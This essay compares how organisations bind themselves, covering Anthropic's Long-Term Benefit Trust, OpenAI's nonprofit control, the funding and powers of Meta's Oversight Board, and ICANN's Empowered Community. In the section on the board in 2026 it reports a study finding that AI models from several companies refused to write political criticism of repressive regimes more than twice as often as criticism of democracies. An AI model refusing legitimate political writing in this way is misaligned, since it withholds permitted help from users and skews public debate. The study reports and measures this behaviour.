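# How AI companies bind themselves, compared with Meta's Oversight Board and ICANN

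## What is a self-binding governance device, and why would a private body want one?

A self-binding governance device is a legal arrangement by which an organisation limits its own future choices so that others will trust it. Governments have long done this with constitutions, independent courts and central banks. Private bodies do it too, mostly when their decisions affect people who never chose them. The owner of a social network decides what billions of people may post. An AI company decides how much testing a model gets before release, and many of the people a bad decision would harm are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Such bodies usually promise to act responsibly, but outsiders have little reason to believe a promise that the same managers can drop when profits fall.

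Every self-binding governance device has a bound party, the company or board whose freedom it limits, and a guardian body, the trust, foundation, panel or community that can hold the bound party to its promise. Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, is a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot take the money back at will, but it does not have to contribute more later. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Its stakeholder groups can block certain decisions and remove its directors through a legal association called the Empowered Community.

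The AI industry has two prominent examples. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a small group of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic has announced that directors appointed by the trust now hold that majority. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later built a large business underneath it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company.

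### Credible commitment

The classic explanation of why anyone would deliberately give up freedom comes from Schelling (1956), who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. His example is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this, so he doesn't believe the buyer's claim that he will pay no more than $16,000. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total. He would then walk away from a higher price, and the seller can see that.

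The buyer's bet is useless if the seller cannot see it. It also fails, as Schelling pointed out, if the seller can negotiate with the third party who holds it. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at that price if he refuses. Schelling thought bets with many people might make a release too expensive to arrange. For a similar scheme, he imagined institutions whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. In a company's self-binding device, the guardian body takes the third party's role, and how well the device binds the company depends largely on how hard it is for managers or investors to persuade that body to release the company.

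Unlike Schelling's buyer, who wants a better price, a body that wants trust has to deal with its own later temptation to break its word. North and Weingast (1989) studied this problem in seventeenth-century England in *Constitutions and Commitment*. A king who borrows money can keep it. Reputation gives him some reason to repay, since defaulting would cut him off from future loans. But a king whose survival is at stake in a war cares much less about future loans, so the one-time gain from default becomes tempting. Rulers also defaulted when they found a better source of money. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. A company that is running out of cash or losing a race to a rival is in a milder version of the king's position, because it values its reputation least when outsiders most need it to keep its word.

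North and Weingast's remedy is an institution that binds when reputation does not. Under the early Stuart kings the Crown raised most of its loans by threat. It borrowed £111,891 in 1604–05, nominally for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented the people with money to lend. Government borrowing then grew more than tenfold in nine years. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to trust the government far more. The government also wanted more money than before, because England was at war with France for most of that time. But the Stuarts had been desperate for money too and could not borrow it on terms they would accept, which supports North and Weingast's reading.

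In that case, the people who had received the promise could also enforce it. Corporate guardians are seldom in that position. A trustee or foundation director may care a great deal about the public, but the public did not appoint them, and they may lose nothing if the promise is broken.

Self-binding is usually compared to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) discusses the long tradition of applying this analogy to constitutions, and quotes Spinoza's remark that judges who refuse a king's unlawful order are carrying out his original intention. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* rejects the analogy because Ulysses already commanded an obedient crew, whereas a people has no such settled authority before it has a constitution. Elster himself came to doubt the analogy, partly because the historian Jens Arup Seip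 commented that people in politics never try to limit themselves, only others.

The analogy fits a company better in one respect, because a company does have a captain. Seip's comment is a bigger problem. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, distinguishes binding oneself from binding someone else and observes that many commitments do some of both. Co-founders who design a trust and help choose its first trustees may give up little power themselves while constraining later investors and chief executives. That can still be worth having, but it differs from a promise to limit one's own power, and outsiders should know which they are getting.

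Sánchez-Cuenca also explains why no institutional commitment is ever complete. A person can commit by removing an option or by making it less attractive. Institutions do both through rules, which people can change. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law meant to balance the budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. Congress could repeal the law the same way it had passed it, and did so in 1990. The 1991 deficit was $265 billion. A commitment is more credible when its rule is harder to undo than to adopt, as with a constitution that needs a simple majority to pass but two-thirds to amend.

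Timing is also important. Ulysses gave his order before he heard the song. Sánchez-Cuenca cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski's argument that governments usually commit themselves after the pressure has started, and so may bind themselves to give in to it. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks this goes too far, because a ruler who has given way in past wars can learn from it and bind himself in peacetime. For a company, it matters whether it wrote its rules before or after it needed the investors who had to accept them.

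### Legitimacy

A company could bind itself perfectly to a bad policy. Whether it should be making the decision at all is a question of legitimacy, a word with two easily confused meanings. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it does.

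People can regard an organisation as legitimate for different reasons. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes pragmatic legitimacy, which rests on the audience's self-interest, from moral legitimacy, which rests on approval, and cognitive legitimacy, which rests on people understanding the organisation or taking it for granted. A Facebook user might accept the Oversight Board because it restored her post, or because she thinks outside review is fair. ICANN benefits from being taken for granted, since most people who type a web address have never wondered who runs the domain name system.

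A private body therefore has a motive to look legitimate whether or not it is. Under Buchanan and Keohane's three main criteria, a legitimate institution must not persist in serious injustice, must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and must roughly follow its own declared procedures and goals. Outsiders often cannot check these directly, so Buchanan and Keohane use openness as a proxy. If an institution keeps withholding the information that critics would need, they presume it is illegitimate.

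They wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which they also expect to have the continuing consent of democratic states. A company's trust or foundation has no such consent, so it starts from a weaker position than those bodies, but the criteria are still useful for judging it.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw that outside laws and norms did not yet constrain its developers as they do the makers of other powerful technologies. The founders also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it succeeded commercially, so they wanted a structure that served both aims. Morley and his co-authors helped draft the trust as the company's lawyers, and their account is sympathetic. A company that mainly hoped to reassure regulators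 and customers might give the same reasons, so the trust's detailed terms are better evidence than the founders' stated motives.

### The legal parts

In a trust, someone transfers property to trustees, who legally own it but must manage it for other people's benefit or for a stated purpose. Beneficiaries can ordinarily sue a trustee who fails in this duty, but a purpose trust has no named beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to sue. Under Delaware's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, that person is an "enforcer", appointed under the terms of the trust or, failing that, by a court. The terms may give one person exclusive standing, the legal right to bring the claim, which lets the drafters of the trust decide who may challenge it. A reform that the state's governor signed in August 2025 introduced the term "enforcer", according to Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative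 Update* (2025).

A nonprofit has no owners who can take out its profits, and its directors must pursue its stated purpose. It controls a company when it holds enough votes or appointment rights to choose the company's board. Many nonprofit boards are self-perpetuating, meaning that the sitting members choose their successors.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The duty is loose, because a director meets it with any informed and disinterested decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public who stand to benefit, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can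 sue over how directors strike the balance.

A special voting share carries control rights, such as the right to elect directors, but little or no claim on profits. It allows a guardian to choose a company's board without owning much of the company. An override is any way for others to amend, bypass or end the guardian's powers without its consent. In Schelling's example of a buyer who binds himself with a bet, an override would release him from the bet without the consent of the person who holds it.

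### Eight questions for comparing devices

These parts combine in many ways, so two devices with the same name can differ substantially. Eight questions help identify the differences.

1. Who picks the guardians and their successors? If the company picks the first members of a self-perpetuating body, its influence can outlast its formal role.
2. Who can remove them? A guardian who needs someone's approval to stay in office has a reason to please that person.
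3. Who pays? An irrevocable gift protects only the money already given. A guardian body that will need more next year has to think about the donor.
4. Who can amend or end the device? The size of the majority matters here, and so does who holds the votes.
5. Which decisions does it control? The power to elect directors touches everything a company does, but slowly and at one remove. A power to reverse single decisions works at once and may cover very little.
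6. What must be published? A Delaware PBC owes its shareholders a report on its public benefit at least every two years, but need not show it to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require that.
7. Who can enforce it? A duty that nobody has standing to enforce depends on goodwill.
8. Do affected outsiders have a vote or an appeal?

The answers on selection, removal, money and amendment mostly measure independence, or how free the guardians are of the company they watch. Accountability is separate. Buchanan and Keohane break it into standards that office-holders must meet, information that lets others judge whether they have met them, and sanctions for failure. Trustees who chose their own successors, lived off an endowment and could not lose their posts would be highly independent. But if they met in private and approved whatever the company proposed, outsiders would not find out, and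 could not sanction them even if they did.

Some of this tension is inherent in handing power to a guardian. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that doing so works as a commitment only if the guardian has different incentives from the body that appointed it and real freedom to act on them. A tightly controlled guardian would do what the company was already going to do, while an independent one may neglect its task or pursue its own aims. He summarizes the trade-off as "the more credibility, the less accountability". Compromises are possible. For example, when Congress gave the US president the power to cut tariffs in 1934, it capped the cuts at 50% and set the power to expire after three years unless renewed.

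Anthropic describes its trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity or share in the profits. This description addresses independence well, but it does not cover what the trustees must explain, to whom, or what happens if they do their job badly.

More accountability is not always the solution, because it matters to whom an institution is accountable. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, but this does not assure the people living under its rules a meaningful say. A guardian body that answered fully to a company's largest shareholders would have the same fault.

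## How independent is the Oversight Board from Meta?

Meta has very little influence over how the Oversight Board rules once the board has taken a case, but it has far more influence over whether the board will still exist in 2029. Meta appoints the trustees who manage the board's money and decides whether to give them more funding.

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the board in 2018. At the time, it was being criticized for the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an outside firm obtained millions of people's personal details without their consent, and for failing to deal with hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. Users also complained that it removed legitimate posts under vague rules. According to the Oversight Board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (December 2025), people inside Facebook accepted that executives should not decide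 on their own which posts to remove.

### From Meta's money to the board

Facebook wanted to pay for the board without employing it, so it put money into a Delaware purpose trust under the original trust agreement, *Oversight Board Trust* (2019). The trust owns a limited liability company, which hires the staff, signs a contract with each board member and pays them all. Facebook said in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) that the arrangement was meant to safeguard the board's ability to make independent decisions.

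A bank holds the trust's money as "corporate trustee", and three to six individual trustees decide how to use it. The individual trustees also manage the company the trust owns. Under the current trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025), the board's co-chairs help manage the company too. This gives the board a say in its own budget, which it lacked under the 2019 agreement.

Facebook named Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Company of Delaware in the agreement as the first trustee. For up to four months it filled both the corporate and individual trustee roles, during which the company owned by the trust could neither have employees nor start reviewing content. Facebook then chose the individual trustees, and Meta still does. It also picks their chairperson, who breaks ties. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* lists six trustees, including Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's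 Constitutional Court, and Cherine Chalaby, a former chairman of ICANN's board. People with such careers probably don't need Meta's approval, although the post pays $200,000 a year before adjustment for inflation.

Meta has gained more power to remove trustees since 2019. Originally they served five-year terms, and at the end of each term Facebook had six months in which it could tell a trustee to resign, with or without a reason. Trustees now serve a first term of two years and later terms of three. Meta can demand a resignation in the last six months of any term and again early in the next one. The December 2025 amendment appears to have extended that second period from six months to twelve. If so, Meta can dismiss a reappointed trustee during half of every three-year term, compared with six months in every five years under the original agreement. It can also remove a trustee accused of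 serious misconduct in a formal complaint to law enforcement, even if no charge follows.

Even if trustees fear dismissal, they can't change a ruling. The June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) give trustees and managers no role in reviewing cases, except for the co-chairs, who review them as board members. But trustees help approve the board's budget, can reject new members, and are the ones who ask Meta for more money.

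### Who chooses the members, and who can change the rules

Board members are now more independent of Meta than trustees are, but they were not at first. In Facebook's *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (2019), the company planned to choose the first co-chairs and then pick the other members jointly with them. The trustees would make the formal appointments. Meta agreed to withdraw from selection once the first members had completed their terms. The Oversight Board announced that it would then be solely responsible for choosing new members.

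A committee of the board now proposes candidates. Those who win a majority vote of the full board go to the trustees, who have 30 days to appoint or reject them. Meta can still suggest names, as can any member of the public. The board therefore largely chooses its own members, though the trustees, who are appointed by Meta, can veto its choices.

Members are well protected against dismissal. Under the Oversight Board's (2023) charter, the trustees can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and never because of a decision about content. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in all. The bylaws make renewal automatic for members who want another term and have fulfilled their contracts, so a member has little reason to worry about losing the next term over an unwelcome ruling. Co-chairs are less secure in that role, because the managers can remove them from it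 without a stated ground, though they remain on the board.

Changing the charter requires the approval of a majority of the individual trustees, a majority of the board members and Meta. Meta wrote the original charter by itself, but it cannot now amend it alone to strip the board of its powers. Meta can also refuse any expansion of those powers, and the trust agreement lets it attach whatever conditions it likes to its consent.

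The bylaws are easier to change. Meta can rewrite the articles on its own duties and on users' appeals if it consults the board and the trustees consent. If a change to Meta's duties would take away an authority the board already has, two-thirds of the board must also agree. That rule matters because the article on Meta's duties includes its promise to obey the board's rulings.

### What "irrevocable" protects

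Meta has made four funding commitments to the Oversight Board. Facebook announced the first, of $130 million, in 2019. The board described the second as an addition to that sum, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* dates it to 2022. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) gives the figure for 2024. The board gave no amount for the latest commitment, in May 2026, but heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* put it at $13 million.

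| Date | Commitment | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | Announced when Facebook set up the trust |
| 2022 | $150 million | On top of the first contribution |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year for three years | At least $90 million in total |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Meant to secure operations through 2028 |

Press reports usually put the total the board has received at more than $280 million. The first two commitments alone add up to that, so the true figure is probably higher.

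All this money was given irrevocably, so Meta could not get it back even if the board closed. Meta may swap the trust's assets only for others that the trustees judge to be of equal value. If the trustees conclude that the trust can no longer serve its purpose, they and Meta will together choose organizations that protect free expression to receive whatever is left.

The Oversight Board's trust agreement doesn't require anyone to contribute more money, except that Meta must cover the managers' insurance premiums if the trust cannot. The trustees may recommend further funding, but Meta may ignore the recommendation. The bylaws did commit Meta to fund the trust upfront for at least six years, but those years ended in 2025 if they ran from the trust's creation. The bylaws also let Meta use the trust's annual reports to judge how effective the board is and decide how much to give it next, even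 though the board's job is to assess Meta.

The board's dependence on Meta's money hardly mattered for the first few years, because the board had years of funding in hand. That changed in April 2026. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited people familiar with the situation who said that Meta had told board members it might stop paying after 2028. They said Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and had signaled more cuts for 2027 and 2028. The 2026 cut may not have broken the 2024 pledge, which set only a minimum. The board's staff were expecting another round of layoffs.

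Meta replied that it had committed to funding the board through 2028 and that nothing had changed. But according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, it had handed over only half of the money for 2028, and the full amount was already smaller than in earlier years. Meta added $13 million the next month. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the board, welcomed the addition in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* as securing operations through 2028. It is less than half of the minimum Meta had promised for a single year in 2024, though the trust already held some money for 2028.

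The Oversight Board can ignore what Meta thinks of it when it has five years of funding, but when only two years remain it has to negotiate for more, possibly with Meta while it is reviewing Meta's decisions.

### Rulings and recommendations

The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations about Meta's policies do not. After a ruling, Meta must restore or remove the post within seven days unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, and treat them the same way if it decides that it has the technical and operational capacity. Meta must respond publicly to policy recommendations within 60 days, but may decline them.

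In a little more than five years, the board published over 200 decisions, out of millions of requests. The board reports that Meta has kept its promises to obey the board's rulings and answer its recommendations. The board has no obvious reason to flatter Meta on this point, since the person who posted the content would easily notice if Meta disobeyed a ruling.

The board's recommendations affect far more people than its rulings do, even though Meta can legally refuse them. During protests in Iran in 2022, the board argued that a slogan that can mean either "death to" or "down with" the country's Supreme Leader was political rhetoric, not a threat. Meta agreed to allow it, and the number of Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. The board also examined cross-check, a program that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal,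 which could leave offending posts up for weeks or months. The board made 32 recommendations, and Meta later reported that resolution times had fallen by 96% for 90% of the tasks in the review queues.

By the board's count, Meta has implemented 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. Engadget reports the same percentage as the share for which Meta agreed to make at least some changes. One example suggests that this difference matters. After the 2022 Brazilian election, the board asked Meta for a framework to measure how well it protects elections, with public reporting. In June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had implemented the recommendation and described a framework with eight "pillars". The board welcomed the framework but had not seen it in use. In October 2026 the board's co-chairs complained that Meta still had no public metrics showing whether its election work was effective (Oversight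 Board, 2026). A high implementation rate is good evidence that Meta takes the recommendations seriously, but it doesn't measure how often Meta did what the board wanted.

Meta also controls much of the information the board sees. It must hand over basic facts about each case, such as where the post appeared and which rule it supposedly broke. The board can ask for more, but Meta may refuse if it decides the information isn't reasonably necessary, or if it cites legal, privacy, safety or technical obstacles. The board asked Meta to regularly publish the data it uses to check how accurately it enforces its rules on violence and incitement, but Meta did not provide the data.

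### Two tests

The board's best-known case is Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. Facebook suspended him indefinitely after his supporters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, then asked the board to review the decision. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension but objected that it had no end date or criteria for lifting it. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty consistent with the company's own rules. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and let Trump back in early 2023.

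In one way this was a good result for the board, because it told a very powerful company that it had acted arbitrarily, and the company changed course. But the board left Facebook to decide the hardest question, how long to exclude a former president. The board also recommended that Facebook prepare rules for crises. The company, by then renamed Meta, was free to decline, but it adopted a crisis protocol about a year later, in August 2022.

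The second test went worse. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking program in the United States and relax its rules on hate speech, including protections for immigrants and LGBTQ people. It would also wait for users to report many kinds of violation before removing them. Meta did not consult the board about any of these changes. The bylaws allow Meta to ask the board for advice on policy but do not require it to.

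The Oversight Board at first welcomed the news about fact-checking, then said it would review the other changes. Its criticism came in April, more than three months after the announcement, when the new rules were already in force. According to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), the board asked Meta to assess whether the changes would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis. It also wanted Meta to publish results every six months on Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections that replaced the fact-checkers. Meta said it would respond within 60 days.

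The two episodes differ because the company chose to bring the question to the board in 2021 but not in 2025. A policy change can also shape later rulings, because the board decides cases under Meta's policies and values, though it also applies international human rights law. Meta can change those policies at any time, so if it loses a case about a post, it can still rewrite the rule that applied.

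### The critics and the board's answers

After the 2025 changes, some critics asked what the board was for. Zuckerberg had once said that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about free expression and safety on its own, yet the company had just made several that way. In Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*, Carozza replied that the board was already working on the rewritten hate speech policy. That fairly describes the board's role, but it also means that the board gets involved after Meta has made the change.

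The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in 2020 that the board's remit was too narrow because users could appeal only the removal of their own posts, not Meta's decisions to leave content up. The board can now hear both kinds of case, but its bylaws still exclude private messages, WhatsApp, Marketplace listings and copyright decisions. They also give the board no power to order changes to the algorithms that determine which posts people see.

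Critics also say that the board is far too slow and hears too few cases. Under the bylaws it has up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90, and by then most posts have long since lost their readers. The board answers that each decision defends a principle that applies well beyond one post, and that it can decide urgent cases within 30 days. The first argument is convincing when Meta adopts the accompanying recommendation. When Meta declines, the board argues that publicity may eventually lead to a change anyway, but that claim is harder to verify.

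The law professor Kate Klonick, who studied the board's creation for the *Yale Law Journal* and took no money from Facebook, treated its structure and binding charter as the sources of its independence. She hoped it could give users a right to fair procedure. She has largely been proved right about the charter, since Meta has kept obeying rulings it could have disputed. The financial part of the structure has proved weaker. The board admits in its five-year report that it depends on Meta's cooperation and "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

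Uncertain funding does not seem to have stopped the board from criticizing Meta in public. In the October 2026 statement, five months after the top-up, the co-chairs criticized Meta for removing the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, before the midterm elections. They also criticized restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was standing for re-election, and said Meta had more work to do to keep its 2025 promise of fewer mistakes. Members who expected to lose funding for criticizing Meta might have chosen gentler words. But outsiders cannot see which cases the board decided not to take.

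### The board in 2026

The board earlier decided that 26 members were enough to run its panels and committees, but it has since shrunk, and in July 2026 it reported having 20 (Oversight Board, 2026). Platformer's sources also said that Meta was sending it fewer cases and policy questions. In the May announcement, Carozza said that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases.

The Oversight Board's remit has grown in at least one respect. The June 2025 bylaws list whole profiles among the things users might be able to appeal about in future. On December 2, the Board announced in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) that it would examine Meta's disabling of an entire Instagram account, which had a racial slur in its name and a profile picture showing Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders.

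The board can rule on AI-generated material when someone posts it on Meta's platforms. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, for example, it ordered Meta to take down a deepfake of a local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. Its recommendations also led Meta to label AI-generated images and videos. But the bylaws define the content the board reviews as posts, photos, videos and comments created by users, which seems to exclude the output of Meta's own chatbot.

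The board has so far offered research and advice on AI products. According to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026), the board studied models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, and found that they refused to produce political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones. None of the companies has to act on the findings. Suzanne Nossel, a board member, has argued that Anthropic's Claude needs the kind of oversight that the board gives Meta, and some AI companies have privately signaled that they are open to working with the board.

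The board would depend less on Meta if it had other paying customers, but it cannot take them on unless Meta consents to changes in the board's governing documents. Meta has agreed to such changes before, when the trust funded a separate body to settle content disputes in Europe, but as of late May 2026 it had not agreed this time. Meta has reason to hesitate, because board members have received confidential briefings on its systems for five years and would now be advising its competitors.

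## How did ICANN's community gain power over its board?

ICANN's stakeholder groups won the power to dismiss almost all of its directors in 2016, when ICANN needed their agreement to end its supervision by the US government. They have never used this power. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but it cannot dismiss the people who run the company.

### A private body with a public job

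ICANN coordinates the internet's root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com, .org and .de. It decides which new ones can be added, signs contracts with the registries, the companies that run them, and accredits the registrars that sell domain names to the public. It also allocates large blocks of IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices online, to five regional organizations. Its bylaws forbid it from regulating what people publish on their websites.

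In 1998 the US government gave this work to ICANN, a new California nonprofit, rather than to a public agency or the United Nations. ICANN did the work under agreements with the Department of Commerce, whose National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) oversaw changes to the root zone. Other governments objected that one country was supervising something the whole world used. Ordinary internet users complained that they had no say in who ran ICANN.

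In 2000 ICANN let individual internet users elect five directors, one from each region, in a worldwide online vote. About 34,000 people voted. The North American winner, Karl Auerbach, was a critic of ICANN who later had to sue it to see its corporate records, and won. In 2002 ICANN abolished the elections, had a nominating committee choose directors instead, and gave individual users an advisory committee. Defenders of the change reasonably argued that turnout was tiny and that an organized group could easily capture such a vote, but the change also removed the only directors whom the public had chosen.

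After that, the main outside check on ICANN was its contract with the government. NTIA used this check in 2012, when it refused to renew the contract because no bidder had met its requirements. It gave ICANN the contract a few months later, after a second round of bidding.

### Why ICANN had to bargain

In March 2014, NTIA announced that it planned to give up its role. Edward Snowden had begun revealing the extent of American surveillance nine months earlier, and foreign pressure to end US supervision had grown. NTIA said it would not accept a plan that put governments in charge. It wanted to hand the role to the "multistakeholder community", meaning the businesses, engineers, civil society groups, users and governments that take part in ICANN.

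This would leave ICANN's board with nobody above it. In February 2015, CircleID's *Proposal for Creation of Community Veto for Key ICANN Decisions* suggested letting the community overturn the board's decisions on a limited list of issues and recall directors who performed badly. The proposal went to the Cross Community Working Group on Enhancing ICANN Accountability (CCWG-Accountability), which was negotiating the reforms.

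The community had a strong bargaining position because ICANN could not complete the handover alone. A separate group, which was planning what would happen to the technical work under the government contract, made its plan conditional on the community getting the power to appoint and remove directors, recall the whole board and reject budgets. The board therefore had to accept new limits on its power if it wanted independence from the US government. The negotiators also had good reason to settle this before the contract ended, because they would have had much less leverage afterwards.

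The negotiation involved 28 members, 175 other participants, more than 221 calls or meetings and over 13,900 emails in a little over a year, according to eco's *CCWG-Accountability Delivers Report to Chartering Organizations* (2016). Much of the argument was about the legal form the community's power should take.

According to ICANNWiki's *CCWG-Accountability Work Stream 1*, the first draft would have made the stakeholder groups members of ICANN. Members of a California nonprofit have rights under state law that its board cannot take away. But commenters worried that some groups could not take part fully, so the second draft proposed a single member through which all the groups would act. This raised a different fear, because members have legal rights that nobody can waive in advance, including the power to dissolve the corporation.

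ICANN's board opposed membership, as Domain Mondo noted in September 2015, and offered the community binding arbitration instead. At a meeting in Dublin the next month, the board said it was willing to help investigate a third option, the "sole designator" model, according to ICANNWiki. The negotiators adopted that model in their third draft.

A designator has the legal right to appoint directors and therefore to remove them, but few of a member's other rights. The negotiators had to write those other rights, including the right to inspect ICANN's accounts, into the bylaws. They made these provisions "Fundamental Bylaws", which the board cannot change without the community's approval.

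The final model was weaker than the community groups' first proposal but stronger than the board's offer. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 01* (2016) argued that it was enough. If the board ignored a community decision to reject a budget, for example, it would be breaking its own bylaws. The community could take it to arbitration and then to court, or remove the directors and expect their replacements to comply. The argument is persuasive as long as the threat to remove the board is real, because the other powers depend partly on that threat. The government's contract ended on October 1, 2016, and the new bylaws took effect the same day.

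### What the Empowered Community can do

The Empowered Community is a California association with five members:

- the Address Supporting Organization (ASO), which speaks for the regional bodies that hand out IP addresses;
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), for the managers of domains such as .de;
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which brings together registries, registrars, other businesses and noncommercial groups concerned with domains such as .com;
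- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for individual users;
- the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), for governments.

Each has one vote. The association has no staff or property of its own, and it can use only the powers that the bylaws give it.

ICANN's board has sixteen voting directors. The Nominating Committee, made up mostly of delegates from ICANN's own groups, picks eight. The ASO, ccNSO and GNSO pick two each, the At-Large community picks one, and the president holds the last seat. The Empowered Community formally appoints everyone except the president, but it must accept the people these groups nominate, so its real power over directors is the power to remove them.

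ICANN's *What Are the Empowered Community Powers?* lists nine powers. The table shows how many of the community's five members must agree to use each of the main ones under the *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023).

| Power | Members needed to reach a public forum | Members needed to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the whole board, except the president | 3 | 4 |
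| Remove one director picked by the Nominating Committee | 2 | 3, with at most 1 objecting |
| Remove one director picked by a member group | That group alone | Three-quarters majority within that group |
| Reject a budget, operating plan or strategic plan | 2 | 4 |
| Reject certain decisions about the technical work once done under the US contract | 2 | 4 |
| Reject a change to the standard bylaws | 2 | 3, with at most 1 objecting |
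| Approve a change to the Fundamental Bylaws or articles of incorporation, or a sale of nearly all ICANN's assets | None, since the board makes the proposal | 3, with at most 1 objecting |
| Ask the board to reconsider a decision | 2 | 3, with at most 1 objecting |
| Start an independent review as a community | 2 | 3, with at most 1 objecting |

Members can use two investigative powers without holding a forum. A single member can demand to inspect ICANN's accounts and board minutes, and three members together can require an outside audit if they suspect fraud or gross mismanagement.

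When a power needs votes from four of the five members, any two can block its use by staying silent, because the bylaws count silence as abstention. The limit of one objection has no effect on these powers, since only one member is left once four have agreed. The limit does have an effect when three votes are enough, because two members can then block the other three by objecting.

If a bylaw change carries out a policy that one of the groups developed, the community can reject it only if that group agrees. The GAC cannot vote on a challenge to a board decision that carries out its own consensus advice, and three votes are then enough instead of the usual four. For a board recall, this exception applies only after an independent panel has found that the board broke the rules when it followed that advice.

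If the community rejected a budget, ICANN would keep running on a "caretaker" budget based on its current work until it had an acceptable one. This makes the veto safer to use but gives the board less reason to fear it.

### Removing the board, step by step

Suppose a domain name owner believes the board has corruptly favored one registry. To seek a recall, she has to petition one of the five members, such as the GNSO, under that group's rules and explain why the whole board should be removed.

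The GNSO has 21 days to accept or reject her petition. If it accepts, it has until seven days after that period ends to find two more members to support the petition. Suppose the ALAC and the ccNSO agree. ICANN must then hold a public forum within 21 days, unless the three groups ask to wait for its next public meeting. At least part of the forum must be held in person, and under the bylaws the full board is expected to attend and answer questions. The forum makes no decision, but the three groups can withdraw the petition if the directors satisfy them there.

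All five members then have another 21 days to support the recall, oppose it or abstain. Their representatives can't decide this on their own. The GNSO's guidelines, for instance, bar its representative from acting without instructions. If the GNSO, ALAC and ccNSO support the recall, they still need one more vote, from either the ASO or the GAC. If neither votes for it, the directors keep their seats, even if no member has opposed the recall.

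If the ASO votes yes, the members' representatives have 24 hours to notify ICANN's secretary. Fifteen of the sixteen voting directors lose their seats as soon as the secretary receives the notice. Before joining the board, each of them had to sign a resignation that takes effect at that point. If they refuse to leave, the Empowered Community can go straight to court.

The whole process takes about 70 days if every stage uses its full time and the forum does not wait for a public meeting. That is quick for a global organization run largely by volunteers, where each group may need to consult people in many countries during its 21 days.

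### The Independent Review Process

People, companies and other groups outside these five can also bring a case to the Independent Review Process, but they must show that ICANN directly harmed them by breaking its articles of incorporation or bylaws. The Empowered Community does not have to prove harm, because the bylaws treat it as affected by everything ICANN does.

The process covers what the board, individual directors, officers and staff do or fail to do. It excludes disputes about who should run a country's domain and about IP addresses. The Empowered Community can't use it to challenge a policy that one of the groups developed unless that group agrees.

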